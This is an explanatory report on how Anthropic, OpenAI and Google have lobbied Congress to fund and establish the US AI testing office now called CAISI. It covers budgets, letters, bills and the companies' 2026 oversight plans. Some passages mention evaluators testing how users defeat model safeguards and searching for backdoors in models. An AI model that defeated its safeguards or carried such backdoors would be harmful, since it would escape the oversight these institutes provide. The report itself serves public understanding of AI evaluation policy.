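# Frontier AI companies' advocacy for public funding of AI safety institutes

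## The US AI Safety Institute and how it is funded

Since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have asked the US Congress to fund a government office that tests those models and to establish it in law. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Its budget has always been small. It received about $15 million in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, when NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion. It has no power over the companies whose models it tests.

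### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government team that examines advanced AI systems for dangers to the public. Its main work is testing models, ideally before developers release them. Evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also look at how easily a user can defeat its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse such requests.

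Running a standard set of questions is the easy part of evaluating a model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance depends more and more on scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Evaluators therefore have to experiment to find the setup that gets the best performance from the model. They then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning, because it may have failed due to a badly written question or succeeded through brute force. An institute also has to develop many of its own methods. For example, finding backdoors, hidden flaws that give outsiders a way into a system, is still an open research problem. Finally, the institute publishes voluntary guidance for companies.

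In the United States, CAISI tests models under an agreement with each developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement, developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the underlying capability. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies give feedback through a working group called the TRAINS Taskforce. By that month, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

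CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, or delay or block a release when a test goes badly. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, states that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

The Commerce Department has powers that CAISI lacks. In 2026 it used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, that decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have run tests only days before Anthropic's model went offline, and the results had little effect on the outcome.

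### From safety institute to standards center

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety in Britain and shortly after an executive order on AI. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company that would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would study risks and remedies together, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

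When the institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its mandate toward national security risks and foreign AI, and made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. A month later the administration published its AI Action Plan, which lists many tasks for CAISI, though IFP notes that the plan's recommendations are not binding. CAISI continued testing and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although early in the Trump term the office had been expected to move from AI safety to AI acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

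On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit its new directives, and a spokesperson told Axios that those with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. From then on, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had testing agreements with the office they were urging Congress to fund.

Events in the same few months showed that the office had little protection. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department deleted its website's description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

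Transformer judged in July that the administration had sidelined CAISI, though nobody was threatening to close it. CAISI continued its testing, its staff were reputed to be among the strongest technical people in Washington, and the White House was working on voluntary standards for AI models in which CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" part.

### Authorization and appropriation

No act of Congress establishes CAISI, and the companies have wanted to change that as well as its budget. In American law, an authorization is a law that establishes a body or programme and may cap its funding, but provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a law that Congress normally passes each year for the fiscal year beginning on 1 October.

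CAISI has received appropriations without an authorization, and an authorization would not guarantee it any money. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If that bill became law, CAISI would still receive only what Congress appropriated, which for fiscal 2026 was at most $10 million.

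CAISI has no statutory basis, so its duties exist only as instructions from the executive branch, which can withdraw them. A Commerce Secretary can rename the office or change its work by announcement, as Lutnick did, and could close it in much the same way. Transformer argues that a statute would shield the office from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. Greater stability might also help it recruit.

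That protection is limited, since Congress can decline to fund what it has authorized. NIST's Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which supports small and medium-sized manufacturers, has been authorized by statute for decades and received $175 million in fiscal 2026. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would end it, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing. Because the program is in statute, however, the administration has to make its case to Congress, while an order from the Secretary might be enough to end CAISI.

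### What Congress has provided

In an early request for funding, Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell wrote to the appropriators on 5 January 2024 asking for $10 million to establish the institute (Senator Young's office, 2024). They understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in capability evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), help set up a joint research center on evaluation methods, and support a consortium to involve the private sector. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 and has kept to that ceiling since.

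| Fiscal year | Appropriation for the institute | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | None |
| 2025 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million, from a Technology Modernization Fund loan |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | About $5 million, from the same loan |
| 2027 | Not settled; the administration requested $27 million | None yet |

The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still follow the instruction. Later descriptions tend to omit the words "up to". *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which House members sent to the appropriators in April 2026, describes the sum as $10 million allocated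 to CAISI.

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across federal agencies. It provided $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP counts half of that in each year, which brings its 2026 total to $15 million. The loan predates the name change and was meant to fund tools and practices for the secure adoption of AI across the federal government, a narrower purpose than CAISI's present mandate.

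For fiscal 2027, the administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by about $16 million, to $27 million. According to the House Science Committee's paper, the increase would support 34 new AI posts at NIST. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million, and CAISI is one of very few parts of the agency that the administration wants to enlarge.

Neither chamber's appropriators have agreed to a cut of that size. The House bill would give NIST about $1 billion, which *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) describes as a reduction of $160 million. That figure is correct only if it excludes the roughly $660 million of one-off projects that members of Congress had added to NIST's 2026 budget. The full committee approved the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28. The Senate committee released its version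 on 12 November, and its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), shows $1.1 billion for NIST. The summary has no separate line for CAISI, whose fiscal 2026 figure appeared only in the explanatory statement, so the NIST total does not show whether the $27 million has survived.

Fiscal 2027 has begun without a full-year budget. A stopgap law, or continuing resolution, keeps agencies open until 11 December 2026, and such laws generally hold spending at the previous year's rate. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported on 19 November that negotiations were still under way and funding levels unsettled. Flat funding would mean a cut for CAISI because the loan covered only 2025 and 2026. Its funding would fall from about $15 million to an annual rate of $10 million,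 unless NIST found the difference elsewhere in its budget.

### The British comparison and the $84 million estimate

People who think CAISI is too small usually point to the UK AI Security Institute, which does similar work and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That implies a British budget of a little under $90 million a year, based on CAISI's $15 million. This is nearly nine times the $10 million that Congress appropriated for CAISI, which excludes the loan. Published comparisons differ, probably in large part because they use different figures for CAISI's funding.

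The funding gap may show in the results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This evidence is only suggestive, because CAISI can do some of its testing in classified settings and may report its findings privately. Money is also not the only difference between the two institutes. Neither has direct regulatory powers, but the British institute has closer ties to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

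IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year. Its analysts collected the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement assign to CAISI, sorted them into four groups and estimated the staff needed for each. They spoke to people at leading evaluation organizations and compared their estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including the British institute. They calculated that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year by multiplying a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover other employment costs.

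On that basis, developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million. Monitoring the field and running the evaluations would cost $13.7 million, coordination with industry and international standards work $10.2 million, and bringing expertise into government $3.5 million. Together these come to $52 million, enough for roughly 150 people at the assumed rate. Managers and support staff make up much of the remaining $32 million. The rest covers overheads at 10 percent of salaries, then outside contracts at 10 percent of the running total and computing at 8 percent.

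The estimate depends heavily on the list of tasks. IFP also estimated that a limited CAISI, which would run basic evaluations and leave many secondary tasks undone, would cost $26 million, close to what the administration has requested for 2027. The larger figure assumes a single salary for everyone, which IFP concedes overstates the cost of administrative staff, but which also understates the cost of senior researchers. The allowance for computing is low too, since 8 percent comes to less than $6 million a year for an office that would test American and foreign models continuously. IFP used British staffing as one of its benchmarks, so the larger figure's closeness to the British budget is weaker support than it seems.

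## The requests of 2023 and 2024: Anthropic's memo and three coalition letters

In April 2023, seven months before the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic asked Congress to spend more on AI testing. A year later, a coalition of companies and advocacy groups also asked for money. In July and October 2024, similar coalitions instead asked for a statute that would make the institute harder to abolish but would not guarantee it funding.

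### Anthropic's memo of April 2023

In its policy memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), Anthropic asked the House and Senate appropriations subcommittees that set NIST's budget to add $15 million and 22 posts to the agency's AI programs, compared with fiscal 2023. The increase included the $5 million and roughly 11 posts that NIST had already requested, so Anthropic was seeking $10 million more than the agency's own request. The 22 posts would have doubled NIST's AI staff.

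Anthropic based its case on five years of NIST budget submissions. Congress last fully met NIST's request for AI staff and money in the fiscal 2020 round, which led to 12 new posts at the start of 2021. Staffing levelled off from the beginning of 2022, and funding stagnated between fiscal 2022 and 2023. NIST had also begun to request smaller increases, seeking $25 million for fiscal 2021 but only $5 million for fiscal 2024. The company cautioned that these numbers were approximate, because some submissions combined AI with other programs.

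With more money, NIST could catalog the tests that companies and academics already used, check whether they were scientifically valid and design better ones. It could also write standards for finding vulnerabilities and for disclosing information about complex systems. Anthropic's most concrete proposal was a testbed for large language models, based on NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which measures the accuracy of developers' face recognition software. The testbed would be voluntary and centrally run. Developers could use it to catch risks before releasing a system and to compare their systems with the best available.

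In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), a post that accompanied the memo, Anthropic called the funding a "shovel ready" idea. Other people were calling for a new federal agency, multinational legislation or a pause in AI development, all of which would take far longer to arrange. Anthropic argued that regulators would need good measurements anyway, since they could not enforce a safety threshold that nobody knew how to measure. It also expected commercial benefits from independent testing, which would increase public trust in AI systems and could create a market for certifying them. Anthropic presented the money as a complement to audits and regulation, but in the memo it asked for no new duties on developers.

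For fiscal 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the new institute, but it also cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent. Even the $10 million is hard to attribute to Anthropic's memo, because by then the institute existed and four senators had asked for that exact sum.

### What Amodei and Altman told the Senate

Three months after the memo, Anthropic's chief executive asked for much stricter measures. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, Amodei recommended requiring developers to pass a series of safety tests during training and before release. Several companies, including Anthropic, had just made a voluntary commitment to the White House to do such testing. Amodei suggested that Congress make the tests mandatory for all models and set standards that a model must meet before deployment. He acknowledged that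 this might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown might be necessary.

Amodei's request for public money followed from that proposal. The science of testing was far less developed for AI than for cars and aircraft, so he urged Congress to fund both measurement and research on how to measure. He suggested that NIST oversee the work. He also supported the proposed National AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power and data, which could support research on testing "in the public interest rather than tied to a corporation". Amodei did not discuss whether developers should contribute to the cost. He tied the spending to binding rules, telling the senators that funding measurement would make rigorous standards meaningful.

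OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared before the same subcommittee in May. His main recommendations in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) concerned the duties of companies more than public spending. He wanted developers of the most powerful models to meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release, and suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. The heads of both companies thus told Congress in 2023 that they would accept compulsory testing, which the coalition letters of 2024 did not ask for.

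### April 2024: $47.7 million for NIST

On 23 April 2024 five organizations sent a joint letter to the leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees and of the subcommittees responsible for NIST. The organizers were Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group; BSA, a software trade association; the Center for AI Safety; the Federation of American Scientists; and Public Knowledge, a consumer group. They asked Congress to meet NIST's fiscal 2025 request in full, including an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. That increase was more than three times the one Anthropic had sought a year earlier, and it was for all of NIST's AI work, including the institute.

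The letter, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), gives several reasons. NIST was setting up the institute while absorbing the cut to its overall budget. Many NIST buildings were in disrepair, and researchers were losing time to makeshift repairs and workarounds. The signatories considered NIST an impartial body with unusual expertise in measurement, and they thought AI could not be regulated effectively without test methods and technical standards. They also appealed to American technological leadership, an argument that takes up more space in the later letters.

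OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among the more than 80 original signatories. Meta appears on a fuller list of more than 90, which Gastfriend (2024) published for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request*. Anthropic and Google appear on neither list. Anthropic's absence is surprising because it had asked for much the same thing in 2023. Google took part at least indirectly, because it belonged to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that signed.

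Many of the other signatories had no commercial interest in the outcome. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and a civil rights center run by the Leadership Conference. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that often criticizes large technology companies, also signed, as did the digital rights group Fight for the Future and organizations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The companies stood to benefit from the request, but this range of support suggests it was more than a favor to the industry.

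Congress did not raise the institute's $10 million ceiling in response.

### July 2024: a statute for the institute

The next letter, dated 29 July, went instead to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, which write the laws that establish programs at NIST. In it, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council (2024) asked the committees to authorize the institute but did not name a sum. The Senate committee was due to vote two days later on a bill to authorize the institute.

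The letter's signatories argued mainly that the institute would help businesses adopt AI. They said that many firms were holding back because they worried about the risks, and that companies outside the technology industry often could not develop their own tests. They expected voluntary standards from a trusted body to reassure these firms, as NIST's earlier privacy framework had. They also valued the institute because NIST had no regulatory powers and a long record of working with industry. They wrote that a statute would ensure that companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice" in developing standards. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, which Amodei had described to the Senate.

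That autumn, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that signed all three letters, gave the more practical reason that without a statute, the Commerce Department could change or close the institute on its own authority.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among the 49 signatories. Anthropic and Google again did not sign. Public Knowledge and the Future of Life Institute signed again, but Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and several other civil liberties groups from the April letter did not.

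OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also endorsed the Senate bill itself the same week, according to Transformer. Google did not sign the letter, but Heilweil reported for FedScoop that it had instead backed two other bills on AI testing that were before the committee that summer, the VET AI Act and the TEST AI Act.

### The two bills

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the Senate bill, S. 4178, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved on 31 July. The House bill, H.R. 9497, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. It was one of nine AI bills that the House Science Committee took up on 11 September, according to Hendrix (2024), and the committee approved it.

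| | S. 4178 | H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Money authorized for it | No sum | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Specialist hires | Up to 30, until 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Testing of companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| New enforcement powers | None | None |
| Information from companies | Exempt from public records requests | Governments could not use it to regulate the company that supplied it |

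Neither bill would have enlarged the institute's budget. The House bill's $10 million covered a single year and matched the ceiling Congress had already set for 2024. The Senate bill, in the version the committee reported as the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), would have given the institute more to do. NIST and the Department of Energy would have jointly run a voluntary program to test developers' models for cyberattack capabilities and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Congress would have had to fund all this separately.

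The Senate bill would have let private money reach NIST through a new nonprofit, the Foundation for Standards and Metrology, which could solicit donations, including from companies, and transfer funds to NIST. The foundation would have received between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year from NIST's authorized funds. In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, a comparison of the two bills for the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) feared that corporate donors could influence the AI safety institute's priorities. They wanted Congress to ignore such donations when it set the AI safety institute's budget, so that private money would add to public funding rather than replace it.

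Their strongest criticism concerned the House bill's restriction on the use of information. If a developer voluntarily gave the new center details of its model that revealed a serious danger, neither the federal government nor a state could use that information to regulate the developer. Tsalidis and Klein called this "highly risky". The restriction had a practical purpose, since companies would volunteer fewer models if they feared that doing so could lead to regulation. But it would have protected a company from the consequences of a bad result just when the public had most reason to want the government to act.

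### Senator Cruz's objections

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the Senate bill was a step toward heavy regulation. In his opening statement on 31 July, which appears in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that wealthy AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products and ask the government to save them from themselves. According to Cruz, former employees whom the companies place in the executive branch and Congress write frameworks and bills, and the companies then applaud the resulting bureaucracy, which protects them from smaller competitors. He called this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to oversee it, and predicted that China would benefit.

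The bill is weak evidence for this argument. It gave the institute no power over any company, so it could hardly have kept competitors out of the market. Several signatories of the July letter, including the Free Software Foundation and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases its models openly, would also have had reason to oppose rules that favored the largest developers. Cruz's point about influence was better, because the July letter asked for industry to keep a say in setting standards, and voluntary standards can later become the basis for binding ones.

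Cruz proposed replacing the entire bill with a 10-year moratorium on the AI rules in President Biden's executive order and similar documents, Axios (2024) reported before the vote. That amendment failed, but the committee accepted others. One would have required the president to forbid federal agencies from promoting certain ideas, including that AI should be designed "in an equitable way". Tsalidis and Klein warned that this ban could prevent the institute from studying political bias in AI systems. Another amendment would have required annual audits of temporary fellows working in government, which reflected Cruz's complaint about industry staff.

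### California's SB 1047

While Congress considered a voluntary institute, California's legislature was debating compulsory rules for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Under SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan and submit to outside audits, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

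OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, about three weeks after it endorsed S. 4178. The company argued that rules for the most advanced AI should come from the federal government, given their importance for national security. It also warned that SB 1047 could slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California. A preference for federal over state law can explain both positions, although S. 4178, unlike SB 1047, would have required nothing of OpenAI.

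Anthropic told California legislators in July that it could not support the bill as it stood. Among other changes, it wanted to limit the state's power to act against a company before any harm occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain of this. Google opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

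The companies therefore did not divide neatly into supporters of binding rules and supporters of a voluntary institute. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified approval that August but had not signed the July letter supporting the institute. OpenAI signed the letter but opposed the bill.

### October 2024: a bill before the end of the year

On 21 October, three weeks after the veto, Anthropic and Google joined the campaign by signing a letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). It was addressed to the four party leaders in Congress: Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. The signatories asked them to authorize the institute before the session ended in early January. They named both bills and urged the two chambers to agree on a final text, but expressed no preference for either bill, so they took no position on the House bill's restriction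 on using company information.

They asked for a law that would "codify and provide the resources for" an institute for research and pre-deployment testing, again without naming a sum. They argued that other countries were setting up their own institutes, and that the United States could either lead this work or let others write the rules. They also argued that a statute would give certainty to NIST's role.

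| Company | April: money for NIST | July: authorize the institute | October: pass a bill in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, on the fuller list | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Anthropic had signed a testing agreement with the institute in August, which may help explain why it joined. Google had no such agreement until 2026. The October list of 66 signatories also leaned further toward business than the earlier lists. The chipmakers AMD and Micron joined, along with the defense contractor Lockheed Martin and the trade association TechNet. Public Knowledge and several AI safety groups signed again, but the Future of Life Institute did not, and it published its critical comparison of the two bills three weeks later.

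### How the session ended

Donald Trump's election victory in November made the matter more urgent, because his platform promised to repeal the executive order behind the institute. Supporters hoped to attach a bill to the annual defense act, which Congress almost always passes. Obernolte said he was "very optimistic", according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Johnson and Schumer were also working on a wider package of AI measures to add to must-pass legislation.

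Their deal had not materialized when negotiators released the text of the defense act on 7 December, Axios reported. A few Republican senators, including Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, had kept the institute's bill and similar measures out of must-pass legislation. Axios noted that the bills had broad support from both parties and from industry, but that Cruz saw them as an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach. Senate procedure lets a few determined opponents keep a measure out of a package that leaders want to pass quickly, and the companies' support did not change these senators' minds.

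Congress passed the defense act on 18 December. According to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024), it contained the first and probably the only AI provisions of that Congress, which mainly encouraged the military to adopt AI. The same day, Cantwell reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, too late for a vote. Both bills expired when the new Congress convened in January 2025. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Cantwell later said S. 4178 and other bills approved by the Commerce Committee "kind of got stuck in the lame duck".

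## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have asked for since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump repealed the executive order behind the US AI Safety Institute. Companies that spoke up for the institute that year were mainly trying to save it. By mid-2026 the institute still existed under a new name, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a plan for federal oversight of AI. They no longer agreed on whether a government office should do the testing or whether taxpayers should fund it.

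### Keeping the institute alive in 2025

The White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan early in 2025, and all three companies replied in March. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department and to build on the testing agreements the institute had signed with developers. Anthropic described this work as national security testing, which suited an administration that would soon drop "safety" from the institute's name.

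OpenAI linked the institute to preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, which the Commerce Department might run through a remade institute. Developers that joined would take part in federal tests and, in return, gain protection from state laws on the security of frontier models.

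Google also wanted federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, made that request and also supported continued federal funding of AI research and development.

In May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had suggested that the government consider licensing them. After the administration published its Action Plan in July, Anthropic encouraged it to keep investing in CAISI and cited the center's work on testing for biological weapons risks.

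### The letters to the appropriators

On 15 May 2025, 24 organizations asked the leaders of the House appropriations committee for an additional $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing. Their letter, published by Public Knowledge (2025), repeated the figure from the previous year's campaign. NIST had not yet submitted a budget for fiscal 2026, so the signatories used its March 2024 request.

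Anthropic signed this time, the only frontier AI company to do so. Google did not sign, and neither did OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, all of which had supported the same increase in 2024. Companies that wanted good relations with the new administration had reason not to sign a request for an institute it distrusted, though their absence does not show that they opposed the funding.

None of the three companies signed the next letter, which 26 organizations sent to House appropriators on 21 April 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI in fiscal 2027, without naming a sum, and argued that the money would support the AI Action Plan. The signatories included the software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that had published the letter of October 2024.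 Anthropic's signature might have hurt the request by then, because the White House removed Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher, from CAISI that same month.

### Three plans for federal oversight

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, gives CAISI the main federal role in testing advanced models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released the same month, relies more on independent evaluators. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), also from June, proposes a new private regulator, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO).

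| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, before release; private assessors at intervals | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | The developer, with annual outside audits of its procedures |
| Who pays | Congress, for CAISI | Government or a pooled fund; the choice is open | Industry, for the FARO |
| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Not specified |
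| State law | Preempt laws on the same frontier risks | Preempt only if federal law is at least as strong | Federal lead on national security; no explicit call for preemption |

### Who would do the testing

OpenAI wants Congress to build up CAISI before giving it new duties. The center would get permanent legal status, access to classified computers and the freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

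OpenAI also proposes periodic assessments by private organizations that CAISI has certified. These assessors would examine what pre-release tests can miss, such as the use of powerful models inside a company and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Separately, large developers would hire an outside auditor each year to check that they are following the safety rules.

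Anthropic has asked for a law that would make independent evaluation compulsory within six months of enactment. The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of the computing used) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted version of its latest risk report. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

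CAISI's role in this plan is less certain. Anthropic assigns enforcement to an unnamed "Agency" and would like a government body to eventually be able to do the evaluators' work, alongside them or in their place. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic still says that it has advocated well-funded teams inside NIST and wants sustained investment in evaluators.

Google's plan involves the least outside testing of models, at first. Auditors would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, and would report confidentially to the FARO. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Audits of the models themselves might come later, after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

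The frontier AI chapter of Google's paper does not mention CAISI, and it mentions NIST only as a body that could write a better definition of a frontier model. Google does say that developers should give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national security fields, so an office like CAISI could still have a role.

### Who would pay for it

OpenAI asks Congress to give CAISI "sufficient funding" but names no figure. It recommends funding CAISI through appropriations and does not propose charging the companies whose models CAISI would evaluate. It also wants CAISI to make grants to new assessment organizations, universities and technical institutions, so public money would also help create the private assessment industry. Developers would hire their own annual auditors, presumably at their own expense.

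Anthropic's main concern about how evaluators are paid is independence, since an evaluator that depends on one developer for its income has a reason to go easy on that developer. Anthropic therefore suggests either government funding or pooled funding, possibly through a common industry fund. It does not choose between them, estimate the cost or explain how companies would divide their contributions. Either government funding or a developer-paid fund could make evaluators independent of any single company, but only the developer-paid fund would spare taxpayers the cost.

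On the same policy page, Anthropic says that companies building data centers should pay for the energy infrastructure they need, and that it has committed to covering electricity price increases tied to its own data centers. It states no such rule for the cost of testing.

Only Google makes industry funding a fixed part of its plan. The plan is modeled on bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid. Google argues that a similar body for AI could attract experts by paying market salaries. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it.

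Taxpayers would presumably still fund the supervising department, and they would also have to pay for any national security testing the government did with its early access to models.

### Who could stop a release

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not approve or block it. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

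The requirement's effect would therefore depend on CAISI's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, argues that the evaluation would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Underfunding could also delay the requirement, which would not begin until CAISI was ready. OpenAI has good reasons to want a deadline, since a slow agency could hold up useful products indefinitely. But if Congress passed the whole plan and funded it poorly, developers could remain almost as free as they are now.

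Anthropic wants the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says this authority should go beyond both current law and the proposals then before Congress. Amodei made the same case in a 2026 essay. According to a summary by Fudan University, he compared AI regulation to aviation safety and called for mandatory testing, third-party audits and government power over unacceptably risky models.

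The framework gives legislators several mechanisms to choose from. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Penalties would range from fines to a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases the agency could restrict a model already in use.

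Anthropic also lists several limits on this power. One is that the agency could not rely on its own judgment of the risk. If the developer and the evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, and the evaluation met the formal requirements, the agency would have no grounds to intervene. Another is that the agency would have to go to court, although it might obtain temporary orders in an emergency.

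Four months later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described a much narrower power to block models. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Bullock's criticism assumes that developers would choose and pay their evaluators, which Anthropic had suggested avoiding in June.

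Hashim criticizes the bill but credits it with good provisions on company security and automated AI research. Anthropic had already listed the bill's court procedure among the options in the June framework. The company also had recent reason to fear arbitrary use of government power, because the Commerce Department had used export controls against two of its models that year.

Google does not say whether the FARO could block a model's release. It wants the FARO to verify safety practices before release, and the existing bodies it cites write and enforce binding rules for their members, subject to a government veto. The FARO might therefore have the power to block a release, but Congress would have to decide.

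### What would happen to state laws

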